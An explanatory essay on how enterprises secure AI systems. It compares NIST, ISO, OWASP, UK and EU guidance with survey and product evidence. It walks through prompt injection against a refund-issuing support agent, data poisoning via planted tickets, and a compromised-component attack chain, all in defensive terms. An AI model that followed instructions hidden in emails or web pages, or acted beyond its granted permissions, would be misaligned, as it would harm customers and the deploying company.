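# AI security standards and enterprise practice: how far apart they are, and why security teams resist rebuilding their systems

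## What AI security guidance asks of enterprises

AI security means protecting AI systems, and everything they can reach, from attack and misuse. It differs from using AI to defend other systems, although official documents often treat the two together. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published guidance on AI security since about 2023, but most enterprises that use AI follow only part of it. Their security teams, usually under a chief information security officer (CISO), tend to extend the tools they already have and put off rebuilding. Some critics regard this as a failure, while others consider it reasonable given the cost of rebuilding and how unsettled the guidance still is.

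A control is any measure that lowers a security risk, such as an access rule, a log, a filter or an approval step. An add-on control is placed around an existing system without changing how it is built. A redesign changes how the system is built, so that a class of attack cannot succeed or can do little harm. Much of the dispute is about how much security a company can achieve with add-on controls.

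### A support agent that issues refunds

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent for part of its customer support. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or code execution. This agent reads customer email, queries the order database and issues refunds. When an email arrives, the retailer's software combines the company's instructions, a description of the available tools and the email into one text for the model. The model is a large language model (LLM), so it returns more text. If part of that text is formatted as a tool request, such as looking up order 4471 or refunding $60, the software carries out the request, appends the result and runs the model again, until the model produces a reply to the customer.

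The weakness is that the company's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model in that long text, and nothing in the format forces the model to treat the email as mere information. An attacker can send an email with a paragraph in white type saying that the warehouse has inspected the return and that the agent must now refund the full price. If the model acts on it, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a similar example in which phishing emails lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker could instead put the instructions on a courier's tracking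 page that the agent looks up. Security people call this variant indirect prompt injection.

Data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, happens earlier and lasts longer. Suppose the retailer retrains its model every quarter on old support tickets. Someone could file a few hundred tickets containing the same odd phrase and obtain refunds on them by ordinary means. The next version of the model may then learn to associate that phrase with refunds, and deleting one bad email would not undo this.

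The damage either attack can do depends on what the agent can reach. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, but agents often get more because broad access is quicker to set up. The agencies mention a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs to see only those of the person asking. The retailer's equivalent is a database account that can read every customer's orders and a refund tool with no upper limit. An outsider with no rights in the company's systems can then use the agent's rights by writing to it, which the agencies call the "confused deputy" pattern. An agent's identity is the set of credentials it acts under, which determine what it can reach. If the agent shares a login with the nightly billing job, nobody reading the logs can tell which of them issued a given refund.

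None of this covers shadow AI, which is employees' use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved. For example, a support worker with a backlog might paste customer complaints, including names and addresses, into a personal chatbot account to get draft replies. Even perfect controls on the official agent would not stop that data from leaving the organisation.

### What the documents contain, and for whom

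The published guidance varies in how much technical detail it gives. The most general document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, issued in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI. The framework groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage) and treats security as one of several properties of a trustworthy system. A retailer that followed it would name someone answerable for the support agent, write down whom the agent could harm, and keep that record current, but would not learn how to configure the database account. The framework refers readers to NIST's general security publications for cybersecurity.

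ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is similarly general. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation runs its AI. Unlike with NIST's framework, an outside auditor can certify a company against it. Certification is voluntary, though a large customer may require it in a contract. The auditor mostly examines whether the retailer has a working process for deciding about risk. A certified retailer could still have a refund tool with no cap, if it had considered and accepted the risk.

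NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile will be more familiar to security teams, because many already organise their work by NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through that list and adds considerations for AI. It applies to any organisation that uses AI, whether built in-house or bought, and covers uses such as an AI's first conversation with a customer. Only one of its three focus areas, "Secure", concerns the security of AI as defined above. The other two deal with AI as a defensive tool and with attackers who use AI. The profile is meant as an addition to a cybersecurity programme that the organisation already runs.

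OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, publishes ranked lists of risks for people who build and test applications. Its 2025 list for LLM applications ranks prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fourth, and "excessive agency", which covers agents with too many powers, sixth. A separate list for agentic applications, dated 2026, ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals first and identity and privilege abuse third. Both lists include mitigations for each risk, and neither is mandatory. They are probably the quickest way for the retailer's developers to learn what can go wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling, but caution that the 2025 list focuses on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

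The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, is also voluntary. Its thirteen principles cover staff awareness, threat assessment, supply chains and the disposal of old data and models, among other topics. The code assigns duties by role, chiefly to developers, system operators and the people in charge of data. The retailer is a system operator, and it is also a developer if it wrote the software around a purchased model. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223, with baseline requirements for AI models and systems. Buyers can cite this standard in a contract more easily than a government code written in general terms.

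The agencies' guidance on agents, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May, is the most detailed. It too sorts its advice by role, with design practices mainly for developers and operating practices for vendors and operators. One of its scenarios resembles the retailer's case. A company runs an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information. It installs a third-party scheduling component without a proper review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions instead of checking again for each request, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack does not require prompt injection. It exploits stale permissions and poor separation between systems, which are old faults, so the scenario supports the agencies' view that AI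 security belongs inside ordinary cybersecurity.

The guidance recommends more than a hundred practices without ranking them. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and a central service should check identity and permission at every request. This follows zero trust, a security design that checks every request wherever on the network it comes from. Credentials should expire when the job is done. People should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. Above all, organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A strict reader at the retailer might rule out the agent on that basis, since order records are personal data and refunds involve money. A looser reader would note that a $20 refund is small and that the agencies advise classifying actions by impact,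 likelihood and reversibility. On that reading, the agent can start with small refunds and leave the rest to staff.

Official guidance does not clearly favour either add-on controls or redesign. The agencies tell organisations to manage AI risk within the security frameworks they already have. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, put it more bluntly in remarks reported in Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). "It's not a rip and replace," she said, describing the task as augmenting what organisations have and adapting their architectures and products. Her remarks support CISOs who extend existing tools. But the agencies also want separate agents for separate functions, with strict boundaries at each handoff, and a fresh permission check at every privileged call. A team that gave one agent a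 single login at start-up cannot meet those requirements with add-on controls and has to split the agent up.

### What the law adds

None of these documents is binding on a private retailer on its own. The agencies' guidance includes a disclaimer that it is general and not legal advice. NIST tells organisations that they may use "as many – or as few" suggestions from its AI publications as they like. US federal agencies, but not private retailers, are under stricter orders about NIST's general catalogue of controls.

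The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to have measures, where appropriate, against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs built to make a model err. The article does not name prompt injection, although a malicious email arguably counts as such an input. The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name to it. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

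Article 15 would not ordinarily apply to the support agent, because answering customers and refunding orders are not among the high-risk uses. It would apply to the same retailer's software for screening job applicants. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This helps the retailer indirectly by making the underlying model harder to steal or sabotage, but it does not affect the permissions the retailer grants. In Europe, the binding security rule most likely to apply to the support agent is the older General Data Protection Regulation, which requires appropriate security for the personal data in the order database, whatever program reads it.

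### How unfinished the guidance is

A control overlay adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. NIST is writing several for AI, based on its main catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The overlay for agents would be the most specific official guidance on which controls the retailer's security team should apply to its agent. At the start of December 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed a concept paper from August 2025 and one annotated outline from January 2026, but no later draft.

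The target dates have moved repeatedly. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. NIST's January outline (2026) put the first drafts in April to June 2026. In May, Washington Technology reported that Pillitteri expected an overlay for predictive AI in the summer and one for agents by early autumn. In the outline, the volume on agents is the last of five, and final versions are planned for 2027 if resources allow.

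Even the outline covers a different kind of AI, systems that predict, with machine maintenance and the screening of job candidates as its two worked cases. NIST describes its list of controls as incomplete, but the outline gives some idea of what an overlay will look like. NIST proposes to adapt the explanatory discussion for all eleven sample controls in the summary table. It also recommends a setting for one, but it doesn't change the wording of any requirement. For instance, the entry on least privilege keeps the old rule and explains that it now extends to models and data pipelines as well as people. NIST also assumes that readers have already implemented the catalogue's standard controls for moderate-impact systems. If the later volumes follow this pattern, a retailer with a mature security programme will recognise most of the guidance, while one without such a programme will have to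 put many basic controls in place before it can start on the AI guidance.

The profile is also unfinished. NIST planned to follow the preliminary draft of December 2025 with an initial public draft in 2026, but in mid-November 2026 the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave its status as reviewing comments. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks, centred on attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December. The 2025 edition already covered prompt injection and the security of agents, according to the OECD's summary. Guidance on incident response is further behind. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, says the agency's incident-response guidelines still need updating and responsibility still needs to be divided more clearly between those who develop, deploy and use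 AI. If the support agent pays out to a fraudster, the retailer and its model supplier have no settled official account of who should do what in response.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 instructed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so in October the overlay project's name changed from COSAiS to COSIS. Earlier documents keep their old titles, so a newcomer must now search under both terms to find all the guidance. The change has no technical content, but it came months after participants at a January NIST workshop asked for consistent terms, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026).

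### Four gaps between guidance and practice

When a company's practice falls short of the guidance, the shortfall can have quite different causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

A knowledge gap exists when staff do not know the threat or the guidance. The developer who connected the retailer's mailbox to the model does not know that an email can contain instructions to the model. She tests the agent with polite customers, angry customers and customers who write in Portuguese. It does well, but none of the tests includes an attack. If someone told her about prompt injection, she would change the next round of tests.

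A policy gap exists when the organisation has no written rule or named owner for AI security. Suppose the developer and the security team both understand the danger, but nobody has decided whether support, IT or the security team owns the agent, how large a refund it may issue alone, or which chatbots employees may use. The worker who pastes complaints into a personal account then breaks no rule. When odd refunds appear in the monthly figures, each department assumes that another is investigating them.

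An enforcement gap exists when there is a rule but no technical control enforces it. The retailer decides that refunds above $50 need a person's approval and writes this into the agent's instructions, but the payment system accepts any amount submitted with the agent's credentials. The limit then depends on the model following its instructions, which prompt injection attacks try to prevent. Moving the limit into the payment system closes the gap, and this is an add-on control because the agent doesn't have to change.

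A design gap is one where the company can meet the guidance only by building the system differently. Even with the $50 limit enforced, the agent still reads strangers' email, can look up any order and can send replies. A malicious email could lead it to look up another customer's address and send it to the attacker without exceeding its permissions. A filter on incoming email will catch some of these messages, but the agencies describe input controls as a partial remedy. To prevent the leak reliably, the retailer would have to limit each lookup to the orders of the verified customer whose message the agent is handling, or separate the part that reads email from the part that acts. Researchers have developed design patterns for this.

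Enforcement gaps and design gaps are not always easy to tell apart. A refund cap affects only the payment system. Limiting lookups to one customer's orders might take an afternoon if the database already separates customers, but months if every internal tool shares one account with access to all customer data. The same guidance can therefore require a small configuration change at one company and a redesign at another. Closing one gap can also reveal the next. A retailer that closes its knowledge gap may find that it has no policy, and after writing one, may find that nothing enforces it. This makes a single figure for "compliance" hard to interpret.

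### The case against vague standards

Part of the shortfall may come from how the guidance is written. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do next, based on structured interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Its recommendations include technical standards with measurable security baselines and a harmonised terminology. The support agent illustrates the likely reasoning. One retailer interprets "low-risk task" to include refunds up to $20. A second permits refunds up to $500, with a weekly review of the logs. A third decides that refunds are sensitive and limits the agent to answering questions about delivery. Each can tell its board that it follows the agencies' guidance, and an auditor would struggle to contradict any of them. On this view, uneven practice should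 be expected even among competent teams, because the guidance permits several readings and includes no number to check against.

The argument is plausible, but the paper supports it with expert judgement rather than measurements of what companies do. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security assessments, and the authors disclose that more AI security standards could enlarge Irregular's market. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, had the paper checked by independent reviewers who had seen this disclosure. The ranking itself does not seem intended to promote standards, since technical standards are absent from the ten priorities that scored highest for importance, while permission frameworks for AI agents came third.

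Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Megas and colleagues leave "AI" undefined so that their profile will stay useful as the technology changes. According to their summary of the January workshop, participants discussed both keeping the profile stable over time and more specific, risk-based guidance. These goals are in tension, because a standard that named a refund limit or a particular filter would be easy to audit but might be obsolete within the year. Pillitteri concedes that NIST's standards cannot keep up with AI in any case.

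Vague guidance explains some of the four gaps better than others. It could easily produce a policy gap, since a company that cannot tell what the rule should be may put off writing one. It probably also feeds the knowledge gap, because staff faced with several overlapping documents that use two vocabularies may read none of them. It does much less to explain why a company with a written refund limit never put that limit into the payment system. Gekker and colleagues point out that cost, integration and organisational capacity can hold up adoption even where a fix exists. Failures to apply least privilege are also hard to blame on the standards. The rule is decades old and about as clear as security guidance gets, yet the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report that organisations often grant agents overly broad permissions at the design stage.

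## What surveys of security teams report

Most published figures on how companies secure AI come from surveys in which security staff describe their own employers. The 2026 surveys consistently show that companies mostly protect AI with tools they already own, and that written policies are more common than technical controls. Their results differ widely on other points, such as who is in charge of securing AI, largely because the questions and respondents differed.

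### Old tools on new systems

In July 2026 Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, and Sounil Yu invited security professionals to answer ten questions about how their organisations secure AI, and more than 300 responded. The resulting AI Security Decisions Report is unusual in covering which parts of an AI system a company protects and where the protection comes from. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that respondents relied most often on general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by security features from AI and cloud providers, controls their companies built themselves, and finally products made specifically for AI security.

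Respondents were least likely to have dedicated controls for the parts that turn a model into an agent: the orchestration layer, which connects the model to tools and data; the runtime data, which includes prompts, retrieved content and memory; and the agent's identity. In the retailer's support agent, these are the code that passes refund requests to the payment system, the customer's email, and the account the agent uses to reach the order database. A prompt injection involves all three. Respondents most often named runtime data and agent identities as their biggest worries, so ignorance of the danger is probably not the main reason they lack controls there.

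An asset without a dedicated control may still be protected. Zeltser counts a control as dedicated if the company set it up specifically for that asset. The retailer's ordinary spam filter would stop some malicious emails but wouldn't count. A restricted account for the agent in the company's existing login system presumably would, although the company bought nothing new. The survey also takes its asset categories from the AI Defense Matrix, a chart that includes an asset only if defending it takes AI-specific considerations, processes or tools. A company that is satisfied with ordinary controls on its agents can therefore look underprotected. AI-generated code is an example of the problem. It was the most common AI asset, but fewer than half of the organisations that had it used a dedicated control for it, and almost nobody worried about it. Zeltser allows that respondents may trust their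 existing code security tools, or may not have thought much about the question.

The finding about existing tools also holds in a very different sample. Pentera, which sells security testing, commissioned a survey of 300 CISOs and other senior executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. In its *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), 75% said they covered AI with tools not specific to it, 11% had tools made for AI, and 64% were evaluating such tools. Respondents could choose several answers, and 33% said they had no technical controls for AI. Since 75% and 33% add up to 108%, at least about 8% must have reported both existing tools and no controls. They probably meant that none of their tools were designed for AI, so quoting only the 33% would make them seem to have no defences.

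### Who is in charge

In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of organisations. One in eight respondents said accountability was shared with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not settled who was accountable. This last group was about twice as likely as respondents with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser infers that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about how to secure AI. That may well be right, but the group has only about 40 people, and company size could explain both answers, since a firm of fifty people may have no CISO and very little AI to protect.

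Other surveys give very different figures for the CISO. In Splunk's *CISO Report 2026* (2026), 96% of CISOs were responsible for AI governance and risk management. Proofpoint's *State of AI Security 2025* (2025) ranked CISOs fourth among those who lead on AI security, with 14.5% according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report*. The research firm Cybersecurity Insiders asked 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals a similar question for Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), and 44% named the CISO or security team.

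| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltser and Yu | Over 300 security professionals | Primary accountability for AI security decisions | CISO or central security: under half |
| Pentera | 300 senior security executives, large US companies | Ownership of AI security | Shared 56%, security team 20%, IT 16% |
| Check Point | 1,042 security and IT staff | Primary accountability for AI security risk and enforcement | CISO or security 44%, committee 40%, CIO or IT 36% |
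| Splunk | 650 CISOs | The CISO's own responsibilities | AI governance and risk: 96% |
| Proofpoint (2025) | 275 security and business leaders | Who leads AI security | CIO 29%, CISO 14.5% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Splunk's CISOs were describing their own jobs, and a CISO can be responsible for AI risk while a committee approves each project and the IT department runs it. In the case of the retailer's support agent, all three could truthfully claim responsibility. Check Point asked who was primarily accountable, but its top three answers add up to 120%, so some respondents evidently named more than one primary owner. Its 44% therefore cannot be the share of companies where the CISO is chiefly accountable.

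### Policies and technical controls

IANS, which sells research and advice to security leaders, and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. According to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), 66% of their organisations had a stand-alone AI policy and 61% were aligning with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Far fewer had technical measures, with 31% logging and monitoring prompts, 19% having defences against prompt injection, and 15% filtering the model's output. The framework is so general that an organisation could sincerely use it without having these measures.

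The drop is similar for inventories and access. 60% kept a register of approved AI tools, but only 21% kept a separate inventory of non-human identities, the accounts that software uses to log in. Only 14% included those accounts in access reviews, where companies check whether each account holder still needs its permissions. A retailer with typical answers would list its AI support agent as an approved tool and review the support staff's access to the order database, but not the agent's.

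Many AI policies may cover only which chatbots employees can use and what they can paste into them. A company with such a policy and no defence against prompt injection falls short of the guidance without breaking its own rules, so the difference between 66% and 19% may not be the share of companies that fail to enforce their own policy.

Check Point's figures come closer to measuring enforcement. In its survey, 45% had documented AI security policies, and 14% had policies that they both actively enforced and audited. The 14% excludes companies that enforce their policies but don't audit them, so the gap between the two figures overstates the number of unenforced policies by an unknown amount. Another Cybersecurity Insiders survey, the *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), sponsored by the security company Netskope, measured more directly how companies enforce their rules. It found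 that 31% relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance, and another 11% had nothing at all. Only 23% said they enforced AI security at the point of action, for example by blocking a support worker from pasting a customer's address into a personal chatbot.

Technical controls are not enough either. In Check Point's survey, 42% of respondents said that teams sometimes or frequently bypass security controls that slow AI work down. The figure is based on respondents' impressions of their colleagues, so it may be too high or too low.

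### Who answers, and who doesn't

Surveys have sampling error because they ask some people instead of everyone. For a random sample and a share near half, the 95% margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. That is about 9 points for IANS's 113 CISOs, 6 for a survey of 300 and 3 for Check Point's 1,042. Even if IANS had picked its CISOs at random, the true share behind its 66% figure for AI policies could be anywhere from 57% to 75%.

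The margin-of-error formula covers only random sampling error, and most of these respondents volunteered. Zeltser and Yu issued an open invitation, and in *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser asked readers to take the survey and share it with a peer, promising a benchmark in return. Answers were anonymous, so several could describe the same company. The invitation might have attracted people proud of their programme or people worried about it, and the results don't show which. Check Point's respondents came from Cybersecurity Insiders' community of security professionals. Check Point's report cites a margin of error of 3.0 points and a balanced mix of roles, but the volunteers in each role may still not be typical of it.

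In a made-up example, 30% of companies have a rule for AI agents, and people at those companies are twice as likely as others to answer a survey on AI security. Of 1,300 replies, about 600, or 46%, would then come from companies with a rule. The margin of error would be 3 points, but the estimate would be 16 points too high. Collecting ten times as many replies in the same way would shrink the margin to about 1 point without reducing the 16-point error.

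Survey answers also depend on respondents' rank, because executives are describing work that others do. SANS, a security training organisation, surveyed 536 practitioners in 2026 and, separately, 57 CISOs and other leaders. Bromiley (2026) reports in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* that 50% of leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, against 36% of practitioners. Bromiley considers this a real difference in perception, since the wording was identical, and concludes that a programme can't govern much if staff can't see it.

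The SANS survey's evidence is too thin to establish that leaders overestimate their programmes, though they may well do so. It included only 57 leaders, so the 95% range for the difference between leaders and practitioners runs from almost nothing to about 28 points. The two groups were also recruited separately, and the leaders may work at companies that have more formal programmes. To compare perceptions properly, SANS would have to ask a CISO and her staff about the same company. Bromiley adds that 44% of leaders said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing AI policy, and concludes that some were claiming both. But 50% and 44% add up to 94%, so the figures are equally consistent with no overlap.

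Much of the rest of the SANS survey concerns using AI for defence, and the following figures are easy to misread as measures of how well companies protect their own AI systems. The headline figure of 78% is the share of practitioners whose organisations actively use AI in their cybersecurity strategy. The 27% in "mature production" refers to the same use, as does the 63% who report significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. A second figure of 78% refers to confirmed or suspected attacks by people who use AI. The questions about application security and red teams (staff who attack their own company to find weaknesses) are also mainly about security staff using AI.

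The governance questions are more relevant. In addition to the finding that 36% had a formal programme, 63% of practitioners complained that they could not see where their organisation used AI models or what those models exposed. While 69% of organisations ran AI-specific assessments of suppliers, 47% trusted suppliers to manage their own AI risk without an audit. For security tasks, 39% said that their organisation used generative AI informally, with no policy, which suggests that some security teams use shadow AI themselves.

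### Sponsors and loose words

Many of these surveys have sponsors that sell products to fix the problem the survey reports. Check Point's report concludes that companies need a unified security architecture, and its last pages explain which Check Point products provide one. The Netskope report, from the same research firm, focuses more on how data-protection tools fail when AI rewrites the text they are meant to recognise. Pentera emphasises testing. Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), the sponsor's page for the SANS results, says that the blind spot is on employees' and developers' computers and that existing tools were never built to inspect them.

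A sponsor can influence a survey like this without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and deciding which answers count as "ready". *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Steve Martano, a partner at Artico Search. He said that most data on AI risk comes from vendors, whereas the IANS survey records what CISOs themselves think. The IANS survey is less tied to a product, but the firms behind it sell advice to CISOs and recruit them, and one of its findings is that confident CISOs have better-informed bosses, more control of the budget and more fully staffed teams.

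The same survey does not define "mature". CISOs with "mature" AI security programmes rated their present AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with low maturity rated it at 7.8. A research director at IANS took this to mean that investing in stronger programmes goes with far lower risk ratings. But the ratings come from the people who run the programmes, and IANS did not measure the risk independently. An optimistic CISO may rate the same company's programme as more mature and its risk as lower than a pessimistic one would.

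The meaning of "visibility" also varies between surveys. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) describes a survey of more than 650 security leaders in which 90% said they had visibility into their AI, although 59% also confirmed or suspected shadow AI. Only 5% of Check Point's respondents claimed full visibility. Nobody did in Pentera's survey, but the only answer offering full visibility also stated that the respondent had no shadow AI. These results conflict less than they seem to, because 11% of Check Point's respondents reported no visibility at all, which leaves 89% with at least a little, almost the same as the Purple Book survey's 90%. According to TechInformed's *Seven in 10 firms see AI code flaws in production*, the Purple Book report presents its findings as directional indicators.

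Defining the terms helps only up to a point. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) describes each level of maturity in a full sentence. The top level requires automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring for every human and AI identity, and 36% of British organisations claimed to have reached it. Only 13% of CISOs in the IANS survey had defined how to create, manage and retire non-human accounts. The samples differ, but the British figure is hard to believe when so few CISOs in the other survey had taken this more basic step.

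### The "51-point gap"

Check Point's most prominent number is a 51-point gap between what it calls intent and capability. Its press release, *AI Adoption Creates Critical Cloud Security Gaps for Enterprises*, gets this figure by subtracting the results of two survey questions. In the first, 77% of respondents said generative AI had moderately, significantly or completely changed their organisation's overall security strategy. In the second, which asked whether their current security architecture could support AI-driven workloads "without significant redesign", 26% said it was ready or needed only minor adaptations. The trade publication TechInformed repeated the 51-point figure.

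The second question does not mention the strategy in the first. A company may have changed its strategy by forbidding outside chatbots, which requires no new architecture. Another may have an architecture that easily handles AI traffic but a support agent that can refund any amount. Check Point describes the 26% as the share of organisations with the architecture to enforce their new strategy, though nobody asked respondents whether their architecture could do this.

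Subtracting the 26% of companies that called their architecture ready from the 77% that changed their strategy gives, at best, the minimum share that changed strategy without calling their architecture ready. Out of 100 companies, all 26 with a ready architecture might be among the 77 that changed strategy, which would leave 51 that changed strategy without being ready. But all 23 that kept their strategy might have done so because their architecture was ready. Then only 3 of the 77 would be ready, and 74 would not. Finding the real number would require comparing each company's two answers.

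The gap can also change for reasons unrelated to how safe companies are. If only 40% of companies reported a change of strategy next year because the others had already made theirs, the gap would shrink to 14 points even though no company had become safer.

### Evidence for each of the four gaps

The enforcement gap has the strongest support. Low figures for technical controls recur in surveys that recruited respondents in different ways and had sponsors with different products, and the Netskope survey included a direct question about enforcement. Security staff also have more reason to exaggerate their controls than to hide them. The exact number of companies with rules but no controls is uncertain, but it is probably a large share of those with any rules.

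A minority of companies clearly have a policy gap, but its size depends on what counts as one. A third of the CISOs in the IANS survey had no stand-alone AI policy, though some of them surely cover AI in their general security rules. One in eight of Zeltser and Yu's respondents had no settled accountability, while only 1% of the large companies Pentera surveyed had no defined owner. Most of those large companies share ownership, and they are hard to classify. A retailer would report shared ownership whether its departments met weekly to review the support agent or each assumed that another was watching it.

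The surveys are a poor way to find a knowledge gap, because the people least aware of AI security are the least likely to answer questions about it. The developer who connected the retailer's mailbox to the model would probably never see the invitation. Those who do answer know at least some of the dangers. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) describes an O'Reilly survey in which security teams worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing. But respondents who know the dangers may not know how to address them. When Pentera asked executives for their two biggest barriers to securing AI, 50% chose a lack of internal expertise and only 17% chose budget. In a SANS survey, 54% of practitioners said that no established frameworks for AI audits existed, more than two years after the certifiable standard ISO/IEC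 42001 was published. Some may have judged that standard inadequate, but others had probably never heard of it.

The figure most relevant to a design gap is the 64% of Check Point's respondents who said their architecture needs moderate or significant redesign to support AI workloads. This suggests that many security staff think small adjustments won't be enough. But Check Point asked about security architecture in general, not about which guidance the current design prevents respondents from following. The scarcity of dedicated controls on agent identities is also ambiguous. It could mean that companies would have to rebuild their agents, or that they haven't yet done the quick task of creating separate accounts.

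## What deployed systems and incident records show

Researchers have studied AI systems from the outside by reading product documentation, scanning the internet for exposed servers and measuring which accounts employees use. Unlike surveys, these methods don't rely on people to judge their own security programmes, but an outsider often can't tell who runs a system or whether it holds anything valuable. Incident records show what went wrong at particular companies, but they mostly cover failures that became public.

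### Security features in agent products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, UCLA, 2026) reviews 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and Amazon Bedrock's agents. It sorts security features that involve a person into five groups. Sixteen systems had scope limits, 15 had runtime approval and 14 had written policies. None of the systems had trust labelling or automated intent checks, although 13 academic papers in the review proposed one or the other.

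Scope limits set in advance what an agent can access. The retailer could confine its support agent to the order database and the payment system, and block every other network address. A prompt injection may get past a limit enforced by the agent's own software, but to get past one enforced by the operating system, an attacker also needs a flaw in the operating system.

Runtime approval makes the agent stop and ask before it acts. For example, an employee might see a proposed $240 refund and accept or refuse it. Wang and colleagues rate this protection as strong but tiring for users, since one coding task can produce dozens of requests. Many products therefore offer an "always allow" button, and each click expands what the agent may do from then on. Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 21 systems have any way to narrow those permissions again.

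Products differ widely in how they enforce written policies, the rules about what an agent may do. In five of the 14 cases, the policy is text that the model reads and is supposed to obey, though some of these products also offer stricter kinds. The retailer's $50 refund limit had the same weakness when it existed only in the agent's instructions. A company can therefore have an enforcement gap even when it uses a product's policy feature as the vendor intended.

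Trust labelling marks each piece of data with its source, and the mark follows the data through the system. A customer's email would be marked as untrusted, and so would a refund amount that the agent took from it, so the payment system could refuse that amount. An automated intent check compares each action with the original task. In some proposed designs, a second AI model makes the comparison. If a customer asked only where her parcel was, the check would stop the agent from issuing a refund.

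### Why no product has trust labels or intent checks

Wang and colleagues attribute the two zeros to experience rather than laziness or conservatism. They argue that companies running agents have learned that a person's own decision is a better guide to what that person wants than any automated inference. They call the 21 products a natural experiment because large companies, start-ups and open-source projects all arrived at the same three mechanisms. They also expect automated checks to struggle, because a request such as "fix this bug" is too vague to check an action against, and an attacker who can mislead the agent's model may also be able to mislead a second model that guards it.

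These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that experience produced the zeros. A company would have to try trust labels to learn from experience that they fail, and Wang and colleagues cite no company that did. The products are also less independent than the phrase "natural experiment" suggests, because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each supply more than one of them and rivals copy each other's features.

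Risk-based approval, which asks a person to approve only dangerous actions, fits poorly with their explanation that experience with agents drives adoption. It keeps people in charge and did well in published tests, so if they were right, some vendor should have adopted it. None of the 21 has, although OpenAI's Codex comes close by asking only when an action would leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent normally works.

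The proposals' newness could explain much of the lack of adoption. The 13 proposals appeared between 2024 and early 2026, so the oldest had been public for less than two years when the review ended, and a few for only months. Finding no adoption by then is consistent with either slow adoption or rejection.

Wang and colleagues are too quick to rule out effort as a reason vendors don't adopt trust labels. They reject it because no one has adopted even the designs that require little labelling, but labelling is work for users, and the vendor's effort may matter more. A vendor can build scope limits from the sandboxes in macOS and Linux or from a cloud provider's permission system, which other people already maintain. Trust labels have to follow data through every tool the agent uses, so adding them to an existing product probably means rebuilding much of it. Vendors who avoid that rebuilding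 resemble the security teams in Zeltser and Yu's survey, who relied most on tools they already had.

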